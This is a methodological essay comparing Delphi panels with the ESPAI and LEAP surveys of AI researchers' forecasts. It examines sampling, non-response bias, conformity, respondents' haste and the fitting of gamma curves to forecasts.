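Who answers a survey can change its forecast as much as how the question is worded. In the 2016 edition of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues combined the forecasts of respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates and got a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years. For those who had studied in North America, the figure was 74 years. For all respondents it was 45 years, and it would have been higher if more people from the North American group had replied.

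Readers need to know whom the organisers invited and whether the people who replied think differently from those who didn't. Delphi studies often provided little information about either.

### How Delphi organisers filled their panels

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people for the 1964 study, and 82 of them answered at least one questionnaire. Thirty-five of the 82 worked at RAND and another seven were RAND consultants, so just over half had ties to the organisation that ran the study. Of the other 40, six were European.

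A response rate of 55% is far higher than most surveys of AI researchers achieve, but when organisers pick the experts themselves, a high rate shows only that many of the people they invited were willing to take part. Colleagues may also read the same reports and share the same assumptions, so agreement within a panel is weaker evidence when many of its members work for one employer.

Sackman complained that Delphi organisers tended to choose panelists for convenience and then treated the promise of anonymity as a reason not to describe them. He pointed out that they could have published totals for age, sex and training without identifying anyone. Such details matter because experts in the same field can disagree systematically. In a medical Delphi study from 1973, Derian and Morize found clusters of experts with consistent opinions and thought anyone planning an artificial heart should know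 how researchers, clinicians and surgeons differed. The median of such a panel depends partly on how many people from each group the organiser invited.

Panels also lost members as a study went on. Sackman cited Martino's statement that first-round response rates were typically 50% or less, although Martino gave no data for it. The only study of dropouts that Sackman could find was Bedford's, on home communication services. The people who left had answered fewer questions than those who stayed, and were more critical of the study as a whole, of the usefulness of its questions, and of its lack of interest in sociology and psychology. If critics tend to leave, some of the agreement in the last round may come from their absence. Bedford's finding doesn't prove this, since someone can dislike a questionnaire and still give the same dates as everyone else.

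Sackman's most alarming example was a Delphi panel on asbestos. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little was using it, on behalf of the US government, to reach a consensus on how much asbestos factory air could safely contain. The proposed limits ranged from 2 to 30 fibres per cubic centimetre. According to a 1973 article in *The New Yorker*, every member of the health panel except a Dr Selikoff had worked as a paid consultant to the asbestos industry or accepted its support for research. Selikoff asked why anyone should guess at the effects of asbestos when studies of deaths among asbestos workers had already shown them.

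Sackman got this story from a colleague's memo about the article and did not investigate it himself. The memo mentions "a few (too few)" independent researchers and the article mentions one, but both describe a panel dominated by people with ties to the industry. Delphi's usual safeguards would not have helped. Anonymity would even have prevented panelists from discounting an estimate because of who paid for the research behind it. More rounds, or more panelists from the same industry, would only have made the result look more reliable.

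### Inviting every author

ESPAI's organisers start from a list of everyone who published at certain venues in a given year, which statisticians call a sampling frame, rather than picking experts one by one. The first two surveys used the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 survey added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. The figures below come from Grace and colleagues for 2016, AI Impacts for 2022, and a later paper by Grace and colleagues for 2023, which also counts the answers to each question.

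| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling frame | All authors at two conferences in 2015 | A random half of the authors at the same two conferences in 2021 | All authors at six venues in 2022 |
| Number contacted | 1,634 | About 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Number who replied | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Payment | A reward of unstated size | None mentioned | $50, or the same amount to charity |
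| Answers on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Answers on full automation of labour | 97 | 202 | 774 |
| Answers on priority for AI safety research | 167 | 263 | 1,329 |
| Answers on extinction, by version of the question | Not asked | 149 and 162 | 1,321, 661 and 655 |

The 2022 survey went to only half of the authors because another research team was surveying the other half. For 2023 the organisers collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066, of which 1,607 didn't work. The response rate was 15% of the working addresses, or about 13% of all the names. The 2016 counts for HLMI and full automation include some answers that the organisers would later have discarded as invalid.

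The number of answers varies widely between questions because the organisers showed most questions to only a random subset of respondents. This kept the 2023 survey to a median of about 16 minutes. Respondents that year answered on average 96% of the ordinary questions they saw, so a low count doesn't mean that people refused to answer. Even the question they skipped most often, about automating the job of AI researcher, got an answer from 90% of those who saw it. Everyone received the question about HLMI's long-run effect on humanity, which drew 2,704 answers.

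In a pilot for the 2023 survey, the organisers offered $50 to a random 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. They also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders.

This procedure meets several of Sackman's demands. Anyone can see which population the organisers meant to survey, how many people they invited and how many replied. Sackman could not have learned as much about most of the Delphi studies he examined. But even with a well-defined list, the respondents can be unrepresentative if about 85% of the people invited don't reply.

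### What a 15% response rate leaves open

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who don't. Suppose that organisers invite 1,000 researchers, 150 reply, and 75 of these hold a particular view. The share of all 1,000 who hold it could be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the other 850 do, to 92.5%, if all of them do. The replies alone can't narrow this range, and neither would inviting 20,000 people at the same response rate. With 2,778 respondents, the usual margin of error is about two percentage points, but that accounts only for chance and assumes that the respondents are a random sample of the population.

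Neither extreme is plausible, but a moderate difference in people's willingness to reply can also distort the result. Suppose that people who hold the view are twice as likely to reply as people who don't. Let *s* be the share of all researchers who hold it, and let *r* be the response rate among the rest. Then the share of respondents who hold the view is

2*rs* / (2*rs* + *r*(1 − *s*)) = 2*s* / (1 + *s*).

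If half of the respondents hold the view, this fraction equals one half, so *s* is one third. Among 1,000 researchers, 333 would hold the view and about 75 of them would reply, a rate of 22.5%. About 75 of the other 667 would also reply, a rate of about 11%. The overall response rate would be 15%, and no one could tell from the replies that the true share was a third rather than a half.

The response rate *r* cancels out of the formula, so the result depends on how much the two groups differ in their willingness to reply. More generally, if a share *p* of respondents hold a view, and people who hold it are *k* times as likely to reply as people who don't, the true share is *p* / (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*)). A high response rate helps mainly by limiting how large *k* can be.

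Toby Walsh suspected a problem of this kind in Müller and Bostrom's poll. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), he noted that 64% of the delegates at a conference on artificial general intelligence had completed the poll, compared with 31% of everyone invited. People who work on building general intelligence may expect it sooner than other researchers do. Only 29 of the 170 respondents came from the poll's list of the 100 most cited AI authors. Müller and Bostrom's median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040. Grace and colleagues report that when Walsh asked AI and robotics experts a similar question, the medians were 2061 and 2065. The difference fits his suspicion, but he surveyed different people about four years later, so it may have other causes.

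The same formula can test one of ESPAI's best-known results. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance that HLMI's long-run effect on humanity would be extremely bad, and the median answer was 5%. If people with that view were more than about 1.4 times as likely to reply as the others, fewer than half of all the authors would hold it, and the true median would be below 5%. Response rates could plausibly differ that much, because ESPAI's organisers have measured differences at least as large between other groups of researchers.

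### Comparing people who replied with people who didn't

After the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 399 authors who hadn't replied and compared them with 406 respondents (although the paper elsewhere counts only 352). On average, the respondents had spent fewer years in the field (8.6, against 11.1) and had fewer citations (about 2,700, against 4,500). Women made up 5% of the respondents and 10% of the others. The paper calls these differences small, which seems to understate them. However, the differences may have had little effect on the HLMI forecast, since neither seniority nor citations predicted the date a respondent gave.

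For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues compared 369 respondents with 589 people who hadn't replied. Researchers working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar pattern in the 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, who wrote to all 2,652 authors at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and heard from 20%. Respondents had lower h-indexes (a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite that work) and were more likely to work in universities. All three comparisons suggest that busy, senior researchers are harder to reach. In the two later ones, people from industry were also underrepresented.

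Uneven response rates affect the combined results only if the groups disagree. In 2023, respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. They made up about 39% of those who answered the HLMI question and whose region is known. Correcting for their lower response rate would raise their share to about 46% and make the combined forecast roughly a year earlier. Women expected less extreme outcomes than men, but they were only about a tenth of the population, so more replies from them would not have changed the totals much.

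Seniority seems to matter a little more for the question about extremely bad outcomes. Of all respondents, 58% put the chance at 5% or more, compared with 48% of those who had spent at least 20 years in their field. Grace and colleagues say that seniority had little effect, which is a fair description of a 10-point gap. But because the two percentages fall on either side of 50%, the median must have been at least 5% among all respondents and below 5% in the more senior group.

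These checks can't detect people who stay away because of their opinions, since the organisers can look up a non-respondent's citations but not their views on extinction. Two researchers might be the same age and sex, work at the same university and have equally many citations, but one worries about AI and fills in the survey, while the other thinks such questions are silly and deletes the email. If this happened in every country and at every level of seniority, respondents would match the rest of the field on all these traits and still be more worried. Reweighting the answers by region or sex wouldn't help, because it assumes that within each group the people who replied think like the people who didn't.

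The 2023 survey provides some indirect evidence on whether worried people were more likely to reply. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% said so about the social impact of machines smarter than people. Most respondents were therefore not enthusiasts for the subject. This rules out a sample made up mainly of activists, but worried people may still have been moderately more likely to reply.

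### What critics say about the organisers, and the replies

Katja Grace has led all four ESPAI surveys, the most recent in 2024. She answered common criticisms of them in AI Impacts' methods FAQ, published in October 2025. Some of these criticisms rest on misunderstandings. For example, critics who thought that only a handful of people had answered the extinction questions had overlooked that respondents were randomly assigned different versions of the questions.

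The complaint about the low response rate is harder to dismiss. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025, by O'Donovan and colleagues, had a rate of 4%. ESPAI's response rate is good by these standards, but a normal rate doesn't rule out bias, since other large surveys may be biased too.

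Critics also suspected that people who dislike questions about catastrophe quit partway through the survey. Grace replies that 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. Even if the 5% who quit were the least worried, and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the extinction question, the median answer would still be 5%. This reply is convincing for 2023 but not for the year before, when only 73% of respondents finished, according to Grace and colleagues. Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and answered nothing. They could see only the first three pages, and extinction came up on the third, so few of them are likely to have left because of it.

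A more serious worry is that people concerned about AI risk recognise the organisers and are keener to take part. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", but it also named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys. In 2022 Grace sent out invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. With each combination she tried, 8% to 9% of recipients replied before the reminders went out. She says this was not a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the invitation. Equal response rates could also hide a difference in who replied, since a logo might attract worried researchers and put off an equal number of sceptics.

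AI Impacts accepts that AI safety researchers are probably overrepresented. A few people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation. Grace's best reply is that respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impact of advanced AI also gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment. These respondents are unlikely to have taken the survey because they care about the subject, which is strong evidence that committed activists did not produce the 5% median.

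It protects ESPAI's other figures on risk less. Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9% for extinction. If they were overrepresented, the mean would be too high, and so would the widely quoted share of researchers who put the risk at 10% or more. It is hard to tell by how much, because the paper's figures for this group seem to conflict. One table shows that 71% of people who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes a chance above 10%, while another shows a median of 5% for people who had "thought more". If both tables describe the same people, at least one is wrong, because the first implies a median above 10%.

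Some researchers may avoid the survey on principle. In 2024 Grace asked people who had declined the survey for their reasons, and 12 of the tens of thousands who had received it replied. Two mentioned consequences they wanted to prevent, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from existing problems. She suggests that such motives might account for about 10% of non-respondents at most, and would have little effect even then. If 10% of the people who didn't reply in 2023 all thought an extremely bad outcome less than 5% likely, and the rest resembled the respondents, the share of researchers giving 5% or more would fall from 58% to 53%, and the median would indeed stay the same. At about 16% of non-respondents, however, the median would drop below 5%, and 12 replies are far too few to distinguish 10% from 16%.

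Other critics suggest that the organisers may want to please their funders, who for the surveys of 2022 and 2023 were Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Grace answers that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias only to introduce it deliberately. The organisers registered their plans for the 2023 analysis in advance and have published the questions and the anonymised answers, so readers can check the questions and analysis for bias without having to trust her motives. These precautions don't show whether the respondents are representative.

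A better test, which Grace herself suggests, is to pay some people much more than $50 and see whether the answers change as more of them reply. If researchers who need a large reward to take part are less worried, the ordinary survey overstates concern. The 2023 pilot came closer to this test because the organisers assigned payment at random. But they soon offered the unpaid group the money too, so only the answers that arrived before then could be used to check whether payment attracted people with different views.

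### Experts who don't write conference papers

Even if every author replied, ESPAI would represent only people who publish at a few venues. An engineer who builds AI systems for a company that keeps its results secret may never be invited. Industry researchers who are invited are less likely to reply, which further underrepresents industry. In 2016, 82% of respondents worked in universities and 21% in industry, with some working in both. Economists, chip designers and specialists in energy or regulation are mostly absent too, although predicting when HLMI will arrive requires forecasting costs.

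The frame also counts every author once, so a student who helped with one paper counts as much as the head of a laboratory. In 2023 the median respondent had worked in their area for five years, so a survey of "leading AI experts" is not a poll of veterans. Sackman might not have minded, since he thought long-range studies could benefit from younger panelists, who are more likely to live in the world they are forecasting.

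Within academic AI, the choice of venue seems to make little difference. Grace and colleagues acknowledged that their 2016 survey sampled from machine learning rather than the whole of AI, but their median date for HLMI was 2057, close to the dates from Walsh's AI and robotics experts. In 2023, the HLMI dates from authors at the two original conferences and authors at the new venues were within about three months of each other. For full automation of labour, the two groups differed by about six years, which is small compared with a forecast of 93 years. These comparisons don't show what people outside academic research would say.

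LEAP includes more of them, because the Forecasting Research Institute invites people to a standing panel instead of writing to everyone on a list. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. It also surveyed 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, and the rest had excelled on a public forecasting website. The superforecasters are the only group in either survey chosen for their forecasting record, which may or may not carry over to AI.

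This mixture brings in knowledge that ESPAI lacks, but makes it harder to say whom the combined answer represents. Think-tank staff make up 35% of the experts and computer scientists 23%, and no profession or country has experts in those proportions. If the groups disagree, their average depends on how many of each the institute recruited, as it did with the surgeons and clinicians in the medical study. Reporting the groups separately avoids this, but leaves small samples. Even if the 63 computer scientists were a random sample of their profession, a percentage based on their answers could be wrong by about 12 points through chance alone.

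A standing panel can also lose members between waves, as Delphi panels did between rounds. Of LEAP's more than 360 experts and superforecasters, 264 answered both the first wave and the eighth, though some of the others may have joined later. Unlike ESPAI, LEAP has its dropouts' early forecasts. The institute can compare these with the forecasts of people who stayed to see whether the critics are leaving first, as they did in Bedford's study. It has no such forecasts from experts who turned down the original invitation.

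## Do respondents judge independently and with care?

A survey of the right people can still mislead if they copy one another or answer without thinking. Sackman accused Delphi panels of both. He granted that first-round answers were independent, but thought that panelists in later rounds mostly reacted to the median, which the organisers had in effect presented as the correct answer. AI researchers who answer a one-round survey never see such a median, but they follow the same news and hear the same well-known forecasts. They also spend about 15 minutes on the whole questionnaire.

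### A point of light in a dark room

Sackman based his charge on an experiment that the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif published in 1936. Sherif put people in a room that was dark except for one fixed point of light. With nothing else in view, the light seems to wander, sometimes by as much as 20 degrees. People first estimated alone how far it moved, and their estimates differed widely. In three later sessions, they made estimates in groups of two or three and heard one another's answers. By the last session, each group had settled near a common figure. Sherif could also push the estimates up or down, for example by having the experimenter tell people they were underestimating the movement.

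Sackman thought the same thing happens in a Delphi study. Panels also converge within three or four rounds, and a director who chooses which comments to pass on could steer the panel as Sherif steered his subjects.

The similar number of rounds proves little about why panelists move toward the median. If they move 40% of the way each time they answer again, the spread of their answers falls to 60% of its original width, then to 36%, then to 22%, so most of the narrowing is over after three or four rounds. The spread would shrink at the same rate whether they moved to fit in or because they thought their colleagues knew something they didn't.

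Sherif's light never moved, so nobody in the room had any knowledge to share. Members of an expert panel usually have some, and they can reasonably consider one another's answers. Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same beliefs, and who all know one another's current estimates, can't go on disagreeing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that real people rarely start from the same beliefs. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a panel ought to agree, though it does show that agreement alone doesn't prove conformity. Even Sherif's subjects may have been reasoning sensibly, since they believed that the light was moving and that their companions could see it too.

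### How far the panels of 1964 converged

In Gordon and Helmer's study, quartile ranges typically shrank to about five-eighths of their initial width. The median ratio was 0.60 for the science panel, 0.61 for weapons, 0.63 for space and 0.73 for automation.

More than half of the original spread therefore remained, so opinions converged much less than in Sherif's groups. Some disagreements barely narrowed. When the automation panel forecast a direct link between people and machines, its quartiles were 1985 and 2600. Sackman suspected that dissenters eventually give in to spare everyone another tedious round, but he had no data to show this, and many of the 1964 dissenters did not.

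Feedback may not explain all of the narrowing that occurred. Gordon and Helmer also reworded questions, lost panelists, and tended to drop the questions on which a panel already agreed and repeat those on which it did not. With only about 14 answers to a question, some ranges would have been wide partly by chance, and those would probably have narrowed somewhat when people answered again, even without feedback.

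### Who changes their mind

Panelists' answers can converge without improving the forecast. Suppose that five panelists give the dates 2030, 2040, 2050, 2070 and 2100, and each then moves halfway to the median. Their dates become 2040, 2045, 2050, 2060 and 2075. The range has halved, but the median is still 2050 because nobody crossed it.

Dalkey (1969) made this point in a RAND report, *The Delphi Method: An Experimental Study of Group Opinion*, and examined which respondents change their answers. University students estimated figures from almanacs, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. They then saw the group's median and quartiles and answered again. The median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51, and stayed the same on 80. Some people must therefore have crossed the original median, more often than not in the right direction.

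The further a student's answer was from the median, the more likely the student was to change it. Students who kept their first answers had started out more accurate than those who changed theirs. This helps explain the improvement, because a group's average tends to get better when its less accurate members move towards the rest.

Conformity doesn't fully explain why the students changed their estimates, because among those equally far from the median, those further from the true answer changed more. They couldn't see the true answer, so presumably some of them sensed that their estimates were unreliable. Still, the "pull of the median", as Dalkey called it, was much stronger than the effect of distance from the true answer.

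Feedback brought the answers closer together than the improvement in accuracy justified. For a given spread of answers, the group's error was larger after feedback than before. A quartile range of ten years in the last round of a Delphi study is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than the same range among people who have not seen one another's answers.

Dalkey also checked whether thinking again is enough to improve people's answers. In one experiment, a group that answered twice without feedback improved on nine questions and got worse on nine, while a group with feedback improved on eight and got worse on five. In another, a group without feedback improved on four and got worse on seven. Dalkey thought this clearly favoured feedback, but eight to five could easily be chance, and the later experiments by Boje and Murnighan and by Parenté found no benefit from feedback.

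A more direct test of Sackman's charge is whether panelists weigh arguments. Dalkey tested whether seeing reasons made answers more accurate. Students whose second answers fell outside the first-round quartiles had to explain them, and the whole group saw a summary of the reasons before answering a third time. A control group saw only the statistics. The reasons did not make the answers more accurate. Sackman cited Dalkey as having shown that medians alone produce as much agreement as medians with reasons, and concluded that the reasons had no effect, but the comparison in Dalkey's report is about accuracy.

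In Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment, by contrast, the people who saw reasons improved most. Rowe and Wright explain this by distinguishing normative influence, the pressure to fit in, from informational influence, which comes from learning something. They consider normative influence stronger but informational influence more useful.

The two experiments may conflict because the reasons differed in content. Dalkey's students exchanged opinions about figures that none of them had looked up, and he warned that he had not tested feedback containing hard information. Knowledge of the subject probably matters too. Rowe and Wright describe a study by Jolson and Rossow in which staff of a computing company and naval personnel answered almanac questions. Their accuracy rose over the rounds on questions from their own fields and fell on the others.

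Sackman's comparison with Sherif therefore fits Delphi studies much better when respondents know little about the question and see only a median than when they are specialists who see one another's evidence.

### What one round leaves in place

ESPAI's respondents get no feedback that could sway them. By Sackman's own account, their answers should count as independent, like those in the first round of a Delphi study.

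But people can answer separately and still make the same mistakes. If they have all read the same overexcited reports, their dates will be too early together, and averaging won't remove the error. Suppose that the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of *r*. The average of *n* answers is then only as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

fully independent answers. If *r* were just 0.1, the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question in 2023 would be worth about ten independent forecasters, and inviting a million more would not help. Nobody knows the real value of *r* for AI researchers, but it is unlikely to be zero in a field whose members read the same papers and watch the same product launches.

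Grace and colleagues report that ESPAI's forecasts changed between 2022 and 2023. The change shows how hard it is to tell why researchers' forecasts shift in the same direction.

| Forecast | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Moved earlier by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2029 | 2027 | 2 years |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 | 48 years |
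| 50% chance of each of 32 narrower tasks | Varies | Varies | 1 year on average |

In the six years before that, the HLMI date had moved by one year. Between the two surveys, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, many prominent people signed two open letters about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. Researchers who had underestimated what machines could do were right to revise their dates after seeing ChatGPT, but the letters were mainly evidence of what other people thought.

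Respondents could have produced much the same result by imitating published forecasts. Grace and colleagues list several forecasts of general or transformative AI from around that time. The analyst Ajeya Cotra had given a median of 2040, a group of forecasters called Samotsvety 2043, and the forecasting website Metaculus 2039. A researcher who had expected HLMI in 2060 and moved halfway towards Cotra's date would have answered 2050, close to the survey's 2047. But copying the previous ESPAI can't explain the shift, because anyone who repeated the HLMI date from 2022 would have kept the new forecast closer to the old one.

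The HLMI date moved by 13 years and the narrower tasks by only one, but the two shifts are roughly in line because most of the tasks were only a few years away and their dates had less room to move. The wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, or by about a third. The same proportional cut would move a task that researchers in 2022 expected in 2028 to about 2027.

The direction of the changes is more informative. The predicted dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11. If researchers had only been following a general mood of excitement, the dates for nearly all the tasks should have moved earlier. The mixed result is some evidence against pure imitation, although different people answered in the two years and some of the later dates may be due to chance. A sharper test would check whether the dates for writing and programming moved more than those for laundry and running,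 since ChatGPT provided evidence about the first two but little about the others.

An experiment could measure imitation without deceiving anyone. Besides Cotra's 2040, Grace and colleagues mention a forecast of 2060 that Holden Karnofsky published in 2021. AI Impacts could show one random group of respondents the first date, another the second, and a third no date. All three groups would know the same amount about the technology, so any difference between the first two would come from the date shown. A fourth group could see recent test results without a forecast, which would show how much technical evidence alone changes respondents' answers.

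This would still measure only the immediate effect of seeing a number, whereas opinion in a profession spreads over months. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so its organisers could compare how panelists' forecasts change after an important new model appears and after a well-known forecaster announces a new date. They would need many such events, because commentators tend to revise their dates when new models come out. They could also ask panelists which forecasts they had seen. If imitation is strong, panelists' own forecasts should cluster around the dates they had seen.

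### When people who disagree have to argue

A few studies of AI, including the three-round Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, have let experts revise their answers. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts in that study judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. These final judgements don't show whether the experts learned from one another or merely converged. Finding out would require comparing their first and last answers, preferably with those of a group that answered again without feedback.

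The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more confrontational study in April and May 2023, as a follow-up to its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, it recruited 11 people who were worried about AI, all of them specialists, and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Psychologists call this kind of project an adversarial collaboration, because opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

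At the start, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. After two months the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Many of the participants who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to arguments they had heard during the project. Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) present the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, as exploring the limits of the method.

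The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they expected the answer to narrow a gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point. Most of their disagreement was apparently about things that would not be settled by 2030.

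The two sides were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would do severe harm, such as a collapse in population, widespread misery or extinction, in the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the worried group at 40%. So they disagreed less about whether AI might eventually turn out very badly than about how soon and in what way.

This result doesn't fit Sackman's theory well. The risk of extinction by 2100 is a very ambiguous thing to forecast, and people had two months to influence one another, but their forecasts hardly converged. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly and put them into opposing camps, which gave them a reason to stand firm. They also saw two rival positions rather than a single median they could conform to. The study shows that suggestion doesn't always produce agreement, but it doesn't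 show how ordinary AI researchers would respond to a summary of their colleagues' predicted dates.

Stubbornness is common but not universal in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they had not, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some in this last group said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. A survey that records only a date or a probability would not capture that kind of learning.

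### Nineteen seconds a question

Independent answers are of little use if people give them without thinking. Sackman complained that Delphi organisers rarely reported how much effort their panelists made, so he timed himself. As a panelist in a Bell Canada study of home communication services, he answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds each. On some pages he took nine seconds a question. The director had told panelists that the questionnaire should take no more than an hour. Sackman told the director that he had no confidence in his own answers.

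He had been slower in two other studies, and described how he worked. He would read the item, think of one or two factors that might decide it, and fall back on a stereotype if nothing came to mind. Then he would make a rough guess and fit it to the scale. Panelists in another study left comments, such as "utopian dreamwork, so I'll forecast never", that suggest similar shortcuts.

The 2023 ESPAI took respondents a median of 16 minutes. Grace and colleagues received 17,793 answers to milestone questions from 2,752 people, or about six and a half each. Spending all 16 minutes on these questions would have allowed about two and a half minutes per milestone, but respondents also had to answer questions about extinction, safety research and other matters.

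| Questionnaire | Questions | Time taken | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell Canada Delphi study, Sackman's answers | 207 | 65 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Two other Delphi studies, Sackman's answers | Not stated | Almost three hours for the longer session | 1 to 2 minutes |
| ESPAI, 2023 | About 6.5 on milestones, plus others | 16 minutes | Under 2.5 minutes per milestone |

Each ESPAI milestone requires three numbers, so respondents had at most about 50 seconds for each number. That is more than Sackman's figure for the Bell Canada questions, but he called any complex forecast made in a minute or less a snap judgement. Delphi panelists can at least reconsider a hasty answer in the next round.

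Answering quickly may do less harm than Sackman assumed. Dalkey gave students between 15 seconds and four minutes to answer almanac questions, and their average error was smallest at about 30 seconds. Fifteen seconds was barely enough to read the question and write an answer. Dalkey said the result supported the usual advice to trust one's first estimate in an exam, but warned that it gave no indication of the best time for harder judgements, such as when an important technology will arrive. A researcher forecasting the automation of every job could use extra time to consider wages, robotics and particular jobs such as plumbing, whereas a student who can't remember how many people voted for Kennedy in Texas has little to gain from it.

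Respondents also need less time if they have already thought about the question. Someone who has spent years on it can write down a considered date in seconds. But few of ESPAI's respondents had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive, so most of the rest probably worked out at least part of their answer on the spot. The $50 reward did not depend on how long they thought.

AI Impacts could test whether haste contributes to the 17-year gap between answers to its two versions of the HLMI question. If it does, the gap should be narrower among people who took longer to answer. But slow respondents may differ from quick ones in other ways, so a better test would be to ask a random subset of respondents to write down the main obstacles to HLMI before they give a date.

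## How are many answers turned into one date?

Survey organisers have to combine respondents' answers into one headline date, and different methods give different dates. Delphi organisers usually took the median of about 14 answers. ESPAI's organisers fit a probability curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. Sackman accused Delphi organisers of making rough opinions look exact, and ESPAI's method, which has more steps, could do the same.

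### What the quartile charts left out

Gordon and Helmer published a median and two quartiles for each item. Sackman complained that charts of these figures discard half the panel, including its most extreme members, and give the results an "aura of precision". A reader who sees a bar running from 1990 to 2010 can't tell whether the panelists beyond it answered 2015 or "never".

He also complained that organisers hardly ever published standard errors. A standard error measures how much a result would typically vary if someone repeated the study with different people of the same kind. We can make a rough estimate for the 1964 heredity item, where the final quartile range was 20 years and a typical panel had about 14 members. If their dates followed a normal curve, the standard deviation would be about 15 years, and the standard error of the median would be about 1.25 × 15 / √14, or five years.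 With a different panel, the median of 2000 could therefore have been ten years (two standard errors) earlier or later. This estimate understates the uncertainty, because the formula assumes independent answers and these panelists had seen a summary of one another's.

McLoughlin's comparison of two expert groups provides a more direct measure. The differences between their medians had a standard deviation of 3.54 years. Sackman's margin of seven years either way was too wide for a single median, but it is about right for comparing two forecasts. Suppose a panel dates one invention to 1980 and another to 1985. If both were really due in the same year, chance would still produce a gap of at least five years about one time in six. The order may be more reliable than this if the panel is equally over-optimistic about both inventions.

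McLoughlin's figure also covers only events expected before 1990. Martino found that panelists' answers varied more for more distant events, so later dates are even less precise.

A larger panel reduces these errors, but it doesn't help when the panel is divided into camps, as Derian and Morize's medical panel was. Derian and Morize found the camps by factor analysis, a statistical method that can group people whose answers follow a similar pattern. They objected to treating the middle of the pooled answers as the best estimate of what experts think. In an invented example, seven surgeons expect an artificial heart in 1980 and seven researchers expect it in 2000. The median is 1990, and adding a hundred more people to each camp would make that date look more reliable even though nobody on the panel believed it.

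### Fitting a curve to three answers

An ESPAI respondent might put the chance of HLMI at 10% within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. One version of the question asks for years and the other for probabilities, so the organisers can't average the raw answers. They first fit a complete curve to each person's three points.

Grace and colleagues use the gamma distribution, which statisticians often apply to waiting times. It has two adjustable numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*. The probability that the milestone arrives within *t* years is

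*F*(*t*) = (1 / Γ(*k*)) × ∫ *u*^(*k* − 1) *e*^(−*u*) d*u*, with *u* running from 0 to *t*/*θ*,

where Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. If the respondent gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ for the years *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, a computer looks for the *k* and *θ* that make this sum as small as possible:

(*p*₁ − *F*(*t*₁))² + (*p*₂ − *F*(*t*₂))² + (*p*₃ − *F*(*t*₃))².

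The example respondent's answers are easy to fit. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of about 17 years gives 10% after five years, 50% after 20 and 88% after 50.

Other people's answers fit less well, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't generally pass through three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and found that in the poorest fits, the curve matched two of the points and missed the third. One respondent thought an event 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve made it 99.98% likely, which cut the chance of it taking longer from one in ten to about one in 5,000.

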